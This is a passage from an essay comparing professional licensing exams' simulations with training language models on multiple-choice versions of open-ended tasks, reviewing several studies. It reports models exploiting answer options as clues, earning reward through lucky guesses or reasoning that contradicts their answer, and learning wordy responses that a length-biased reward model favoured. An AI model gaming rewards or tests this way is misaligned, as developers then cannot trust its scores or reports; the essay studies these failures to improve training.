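For years, part of the score came from a checklist that gave a point for each important piece of information the candidate got from the patient. Candidates lost no points for unnecessary questions, only time. They therefore memorised lists of questions and asked as many as they could before time ran out, a method that published study guides supported. A good doctor, by contrast, chooses each question based on the last answer. According to Clauser and colleagues, the examiners eventually dropped the checklist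 and scored the history from what candidates wrote down afterwards. This rewarded candidates for recognising what mattered for the diagnosis rather than for asking about everything.

A healthy actor also can't produce an abnormal heart sound. Candidates who knew this had less reason to listen for one, and some recorded that a finding was absent without having checked.

Some evidence linked the scores to performance outside the test. A 2013 study found a modest relation between candidates' communication scores and the communication ratings that directors of hospital training programmes later gave them. Neither measure was very reliable, so the true relation may be stronger.

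The examination cost about $1,300, and candidates had to travel to one of five cities to take it. The pandemic stopped it in March 2020, and in January 2021 its sponsors announced that they would not bring it back. The computer cases can't replace it, because USMLE says they don't measure skills that require human interaction, such as taking a history, examining a patient and providing emotional support. For example, a candidate who clicks "Chest/Lung" reads the findings of a perfectly performed examination.

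### Architects, accountants, nurses and lawyers

Other professions have tried to score realistic work, with different results. The architects' examination went furthest in letting candidates produce something. Around 2013, its 11 drawing tasks took up roughly half of its 28 hours. A candidate might use simplified drawing software to design a firehouse for a small town from a list of requirements. The scoring program checked both the layout and whether the design worked, for example by simulating a rainstorm to see whether water drained away from the building. It graded small features as acceptable, intermediate or unacceptable, then combined these grades step by step into a grade for the whole design, giving more weight to the critical features.

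The version of the examination introduced in November 2016 had no drawing tasks, and candidates last took them in 2018. Their replacements include questions in which candidates mark a spot on a drawing or drag elements into place, and case studies with a set of documents to consult. Most of these are selected-response questions. A program can still check where a candidate puts a staircase, but candidates no longer start a design from an empty site.

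The accounting examination has kept its simulations, which require less of candidates. In one common type, candidates fill in a spreadsheet or a tax form. Experts specify the correct value for each cell and how far an answer may differ from it. The scoring program can also calculate the correct value of one cell from what the candidate entered in another, so that one early mistake doesn't make later answers wrong too. The program scores only the cells, so candidates can use any method to reach their answers. Since the examination was redesigned in January 2024, simulations have counted for half the score in most sections.

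The nurses' licensing examination added case studies in April 2023. Each one follows a patient through six questions, from noticing what matters in the notes to judging whether the treatment worked. Candidates choose from options, for instance by highlighting phrases or completing a table, so scoring doesn't require interpreting their answers. Some questions that allow any number of selections subtract a point for each wrong one, with a minimum score of zero. As in the medical cases, this discourages candidates from choosing everything.

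A first group of jurisdictions introduced the new bar examination in July 2026. It combines multiple-choice questions, sets of questions about a single client's situation, and longer tasks in which candidates draft a legal document from a file of materials. People mark the longer written work. A lawyer's letter can fail because of one badly chosen sentence, which a list of actions would not record.

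In these examinations, computers score the work when the requirements can be fully written into a program, as with a tax form, or when candidates act through a limited set of commands, as in the medical cases. The architects' tasks met the first condition and were still dropped, so computer scoring does not guarantee that a simulation will stay in use.

### Why medicine could afford simulations

Almost all the cost of a simulated case comes before anyone takes it, whereas marking essays by hand costs about the same per student however many there are. Suppose a case costs $100,000 to write, program and test (an invented figure). If 20,000 candidates take it before it becomes too well known to reuse, it costs $5 per candidate. If a medical school uses it for one year with 150 students, it costs $667 per student. This fits Clauser and colleagues' observation that medical schools and other health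 professions made relatively little use of such cases, even after the licensing examination had used them for more than a decade.

Candidates also pay for the test themselves. iatroX gives the 2026 fee for Step 3 as $955, more than seventy times what Vermont spent per student on scoring its portfolios. Someone about to practise medicine can expect to earn the fee back quickly, and an error in licensing may harm patients for years. A state that tests every child each spring does not have that much money or two days of testing time for each child.

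The developers also had a long time to work on the cases. Major trials were under way by 1989, and the cases entered the licensing examination in 1999, a longer period than California's and Kentucky's performance tests lasted.

Finally, medicine gave the designers a defined job to simulate. Doctors disagree in marginal cases, as the 2013 comparison of expert panels suggests, but nearly all of them would release trapped air from a chest before ordering a scan. This agreement lets the designers decide in advance which of more than 2,000 actions help, harm or make no difference. Medical opinion also changes, so the scoring has to be updated. In the arthritis case, prescribing an opioid now lowers the score because of concern about opioid overuse.

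## Language models trained on multiple-choice versions of open-ended tasks

Physicians spend many hours working out how to score one simulated patient case. A language model trains on thousands of tasks, and for many of them, such as writing a story or giving advice, no panel could list the right steps in advance. Some developers therefore turn these tasks into multiple-choice questions. The model reads finished responses and picks the best one, and a program checks the letter it chose.

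In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu trained language models on multiple-choice versions of open-ended tasks. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Picking the better response

Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 examples from existing preference datasets. Each example has a request and two responses, one of which the dataset marks as preferred. In one example, someone asks how to prepare a cup of herb tea. One response describes boiling the water in a saucepan and straining out the herbs, while the other describes using a teapot and suggests honey. The model sees both responses in random order, reasons in writing about which is better, and ends with A or B. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The reasoning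 itself isn't graded, and the model never has to write its own response to the request.

The researchers first trained only on such questions, and the model's responses stayed far shorter than those of a model trained to write full answers. That is hardly surprising when a letter is all the question asks for, but they considered it a serious enough problem to add some practice at writing. The final method maximises:

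**J(θ) = E[V(a, b)] + 0.1 × E[R(x, y)]**

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and E for an average over many requests and attempts. In the first term, a is the response the model picks, b is the preferred response, and V is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In the second term, y is a response the model writes to request x, and R is its score from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The second term uses only about 1,000 requests.

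For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting models on about 20,000 requests with the reward model alone. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the preference pairs to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without having the model reason or pick between them. The table gives results for a model with 14 billion parameters that already reasoned in writing before answering.

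| Training | Creative Writing v3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 15.5 | 32.7 |
| DPO on the preference pairs | 58.3 | 17.9 | 33.8 |
| Reward model, requests from the preference pairs | 63.8 | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| Multiple-choice, plus 5% of those requests | 68.5 | 25.1 | 35.6 |
| Reward model, more varied requests | 69.5 | 28.8 | 37.5 |
| Multiple-choice, plus 5% of the varied requests | 75.7 | 39.4 | 40.8 |

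With the varied requests, multiple-choice training beat the reward model by 3.3 points on average and also did better on creative writing. Nearly half of the average gain came from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the responses. The gain over the reward model was 2.3 points for a smaller reasoning model and 0.5 for a model that didn't reason in writing before answering.

The small amount of writing practice mattered a great deal. The two multiple-choice runs used the same questions and differed only in the roughly one thousand requests for which the model wrote full responses. The run with more varied requests scored 5.2 points higher, a larger gap than the one between multiple-choice training and the reward model. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for training on those thousand requests alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in writing came from answering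 multiple-choice questions.

### What guessing does to the reward

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among n options on the rest. The share of attempts that earn a reward is:

**k + (1 − k) / n**

The second part of the sum is luck. The table shows how much of the reward it accounts for.

| Options | Rewarded, if the model knows 40% | Lucky share of rewards | Rewarded, if the model knows 10% | Lucky share of rewards |
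|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% | 55% | 82% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | 33% | 69% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% | 19% | 47% |

Lucky guesses matter most when the model knows little, which is when it has the most to learn. Zhang and colleagues dropped questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. This sensibly removes easy questions, which teach little, but it keeps questions on which the model can only guess, because it gets those right about half the time.

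The harm from lucky guesses depends on how training uses the rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for that question, and less likely if it was below. When the model is guessing, about eight attempts are rewarded. If their reasoning is no different from that in the other attempts, training pushes the model in random directions, and over thousands of questions the pushes largely cancel out. This wastes effort, much as blind guessing adds noise to an examination.

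Clues do more damage. If the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of the pairs (an invented figure), a model that knows 40% of the answers and picks the longer response on the rest will earn a reward 76% of the time, instead of the 70% it would earn by guessing at random. Training will consistently strengthen the habit of picking the longer response, just as test-wiseness gives a student the same advantage on every version of a test.

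A model can also earn reward when its reasoning doesn't support its answer. Zhang and colleagues print an example in which a model trained only on multiple-choice questions chooses between two herb tea recipes. The model calls the first recipe more straightforward and better suited to the request, then answers B, the second recipe. If B is the preferred answer in the dataset, that attempt earns full reward.

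Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer to a factual question through flawed reasoning. A language model judged the reasoning, and people checked its judgements. The rate was 24.1% of attempts with two answer options and 9.5% with ten. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would guess correctly on 30% of questions with two options and 6% with ten, so the measured rate falls more slowly than guessing alone predicts. If only the guessing depended on the number of options, the two measured rates would imply that about 6% of attempts would be rewarded despite flawed reasoning, however many options there were.

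Training also works better with distractors that the model often chooses. Guo and colleagues cut questions down to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, and varied the distractor. When they kept the distractor that the model chose least often, it learned to answer many questions correctly every time, wrote less reasoning, and scored 49.4% on a later ten-option test. With the distractor it chose most often, it scored 53.2%. A second model scored 39.9% with its least-chosen distractor and 47.0% with its most-chosen one.

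Another remedy is to penalise wrong answers, as some licensing examinations do. If a question has two options and the scoring gives +1 for the right answer, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", a blind guess earns 0 on average. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend borrowing such rules from educational testing, including the elimination scoring that Traub and Fisher used with eighth-graders. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports that such scoring can curb models' guessing and better predict which models users prefer. Both papers are about testing models, so they don't show whether the same rules would make better training rewards.

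### Options as clues

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of three widely used tests and asked 12 models to pick the right answer after seeing only the options. All of them did well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a school science test where guessing would give about 25%.

Sometimes the models relied on superficial clues. In one example, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the hidden question was which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. A model correctly picked the engine, but because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out.

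More often, the models' written reasoning drew on knowledge. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model worked out that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose trees. When models tried to infer the missing science question, their version had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases where they picked the right option and 9% of the cases where they picked a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues compare this to an educated guess by a student with partial knowledge, and argue that a high score on the options alone doesn't prove that a test is bad.

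That is a fair defence of the format as a test of knowledge, but it is less reassuring about training, because a model that works backwards from the options is practising something it can't do when a user asks it to write. In a small training experiment in the same paper, reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on complete questions more than its accuracy when it saw only the options. In that case, the training didn't mainly teach the model to exploit the options.

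Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help models that also see the question. They gave 27 models the same questions from 15 tests, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

Luck explains only part of such a gap. In an invented example, a model that gets 60% right without options should get 70% with four options if it guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it gets 92%, the other 22 points come from using the options, which is how Raman and colleagues define exploitation. A reasoning model worked out an answer and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases where it was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap may come from the marking, because a program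 compared the free answers with the official ones and could have rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from using the options to find the answer. On a ten-option test designed to be harder, reasoning models could still beat chance when they saw only the options. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" on a quarter of the four-option questions worked better. When models saw only the options, this cut the reasoning models' advantage over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. The best method was to let the model reason before it saw any options and then pick one immediately. Scores obtained this way remained a good indicator of how well models did without options.

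### Training with the options and without them

If options help a model find the answer, a developer might do better to remove them before training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Nemotron-CrossThink* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, many of them multiple-choice. They also trained it on a version of the questions without options, so that it had to produce short answers. Without options in training, the model averaged 56.9 on seven tests, compared with 55.7 with them. Its average was also higher on the five tests of general reasoning, several of which are multiple-choice. Similarly, students in Stanger-Hall's biology course did better on multiple-choice questions if their examinations had included written ones.

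Akter and colleagues also trained the model on one source of questions at a time. Training only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, lowered its score on one mathematics test from 48.3 to 22.0 and on another from 40 to 5. Even its MMLU score fell, from 74.2 to 69.8. The format can't be the only reason, because training on a different set of multiple-choice questions raised the first mathematics score to 54.2. Training only on artificially generated mathematics problems without answer options lowered the MMLU score to 54.0. Narrow practice in either format seems to have damaged other abilities.

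Removing the options makes answers harder to score, because a program must then recognise the right answer in the model's own words. In an example from Akter and colleagues, a model gets no reward for answering "the sky is generally blue most times" when the expected answer is "Sky is blue". They kept only questions whose answers had ten words or fewer, and open questions scored this way are close to fill-in-the-blank questions.

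Guo and colleagues, who favour keeping the answer options, compared several approaches using medical questions. In their own method, a language model writes new distractors, and the training set includes the ones that the model being trained most often chooses. Human question-writers are similarly advised to use students' common mistakes. The method needs a check for distractors that are accidentally correct, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". This problem occurred in 4.4% of a sample of 5,000 questions. The table shows average scores on five medical tests.

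| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original options | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Options removed (best of three ways) | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Options with harder distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Training with harder distractors gave the best results overall, but four of the five tests were multiple-choice. On the fifth, which asked for short answers, the Llama model scored 77.6 after training with harder distractors, 78.0 without any training, and up to 78.8 after training without options. The Qwen model still scored highest with harder distractors on that test, so familiarity with the multiple-choice format explains only part of the advantage.

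Even the number of options can matter. Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options, then tested them with each number of options. On average, models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and did worse the further apart the numbers were. Similarly, people in Finley and Benjamin's experiments learned what suited the kind of recall they expected.

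### From picking to writing

Users seldom ask a model to choose from a list. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that at most 7.2% of requests ask it to evaluate or compare something, and that nearly all the others ask for free text. They also note that the answers language models pick are inconsistent with the answers they produce, and conclude that picking and producing answers are separate skills. Training on one may still improve the other.

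Some evidence suggests that training a model to judge answers also helps it produce them. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that models trained only to criticise answers became significantly better at producing them. The improvement was far smaller than from training on producing answers, and training on both worked best. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), training a model to judge solutions to programming problems raised the share of problems it solved itself from 65.4% to 68.5%. Rewarding the model for ranking several solutions correctly improved its own problem-solving more than rewarding it for selecting the best one. A ranking gives more information about each solution than a single choice does, so multiple-choice questions with one correct answer may be a poor way to practise judging.

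Those tasks had answers that a program could check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied open-ended conversation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. The "web questions" came from an earlier project that had converted knowledge from many subjects into questions with checkable answers. In the AlpacaEval column, a higher score means that a judge model preferred the trained model's responses over a rival's more often, after an adjustment for length.

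| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems | Automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Automatic check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable answers improved conversation substantially from a very low start, but much less than training with the reward model did. More data didn't close the gap, since a model from the earlier project trained on 46 times as many automatically checked web questions scored 30.3. A model trained on chat requests, without an answer key, did about as well in mathematics as one trained on mathematics problems.

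The reward model and the judge both reflect learned preferences, so the reward-model runs may have had an advantage in matching the judge's preferences. Yin and colleagues checked for the most obvious form of this advantage by discounting length and formatting on a second conversation test. The model trained on chat requests still led, 77.0 to 62.8.

The two experiments checked different things, which may be why these results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose multiple-choice training beat a reward model. Yin and colleagues' automatic checks rewarded correct facts and calculations, while Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions asked which of two essays or pieces of advice was better. Those questions replace an open-ended task with a checkable one too, but they test more of what makes writing good. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in some writing, and their reward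 model may have been a weak baseline, since it left the average score of their smaller reasoning model almost unchanged, at 29.0.

### When the judge is the problem

A developer who keeps tasks open-ended needs a way to score the model's writing during training, and the scoring method can distort the result as badly as a list of options. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), one reward model gave higher scores mainly to longer responses, so the model trained on those scores learned to write longer responses. Another language model, used as a judge, rated them highly, but human evaluators often disliked them as wordy and still incomplete.

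Converting the task to multiple choice makes this failure harder. The two herb-tea recipes are fixed before training begins, so the model can't increase its reward by writing a longer one. It can still learn that the preferred responses in the datasets tend to be long, and it may carry that preference into its own writing. But it can't keep producing new text that exploits a weakness in the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's responses were about as long as those of the model trained with the reward model.

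The answers still depend on judgement, because a person or program decided which recipe was better when the dataset was made. A mistaken or prejudiced decision becomes the official answer. As with the rules for simulated patients, a developer can inspect and correct those decisions before training starts, which is easier than monitoring a reward model as it scores thousands of new responses in every round.

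Conversion also provides far more training material. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a method for turning internet text that no program could check into multiple-choice tasks, which produced more than 700,000 of them. Some models had stopped improving on the usual training questions, but they improved again in mathematics, programming and science when trained on the new tasks. An imperfect question may be well worth using if the alternative is no further training in a subject.

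### Students and models as learners

Scores in schools rose faster than learning because people changed their behaviour to raise them. A model changes because training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. In each round at Baidu, the model made 8,192 attempts, 16 at each of 512 prompts. The school findings on coaching are more worrying for models, because teachers in Texas or Kentucky had to notice a pattern in the test before they could coach students on it, whereas training can strengthen a pattern that nobody has noticed. Memorised questions are a smaller concern where the training set is very large. Kentucky's teachers had only a few reused tasks to remember, while *Golden Goose* offers hundreds of thousands.

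Teachers could also resist the pressure. A teacher who suspects that a child has only learned to circle one ice cream cone can ask for two-thirds of nine sticks, and many teachers kept setting essays that no test required. A model in training has no such teacher unless its developers fill that role, so drilling is more of a danger. The researchers at Baidu did this when they noticed the short responses and added writing practice. But teachers also caused some of the inflation by rephrasing questions during tests or raising marks afterwards, which a program that compares letters doesn't do.

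Training on multiple-choice questions can make a model lose abilities that a student would keep. A history student who practises only multiple-choice questions for a year may not write any better, but is unlikely to forget how to write. The model trained on MMLU questions lost more than half of its score on a mathematics test. Schools worried mainly that drilling left other skills untaught, but developers also have to worry that a model will lose skills it already has.

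Wrong options are probably less harmful to models than to students. Students who choose a wrong option and aren't corrected tend to remember it as true, whereas a model in training always gets a lower reward for a wrong choice than for a right one. But the reward is only a number, so it can't show that a correct choice came from bad reasoning.

The most reassuring difference is that a developer can copy a model, train one copy with answer options and one without, and give both the same audit test, whereas researchers could not send the same third-graders through school twice. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took less than three and a half hours on one machine with eight processors. If the audit goes badly, the developer can return to the copy saved before training, which a school can't do after a year of lessons. Training the largest models costs far more,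 so developers have to rely partly on small experiments. The experiments described here used models of about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Developers can also check the questions before using them. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools based on educational research, flags multiple-choice questions that have leaked into training data, contain shortcuts or break the rules of good question-writing.

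Audits can mislead too. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered a science question correctly before and after reinforcement learning. Before, it stated the answer in an ordinary sentence. Afterwards, it put the letter in the box used in its training. A marking program that checks only the box would count this as an improvement. Developers who repeatedly choose the version with the best audit score will also eventually be optimizing for the audit.

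Cheap audits work best for questions with short answers, where a developer can remove the options and see whether the score drops. To find out whether training on multiple-choice questions makes a model write better essays, someone has to judge the essays. If a language model judges them, the audit may share the faults of the reward, as it did when the judge approved of long answers that people disliked. An audit is more trustworthy if people read the essays, but this brings the sort of cost that led states to give up written tests. A developer may need only a few hundred essays from one model, though, while the states needed a score for every child.
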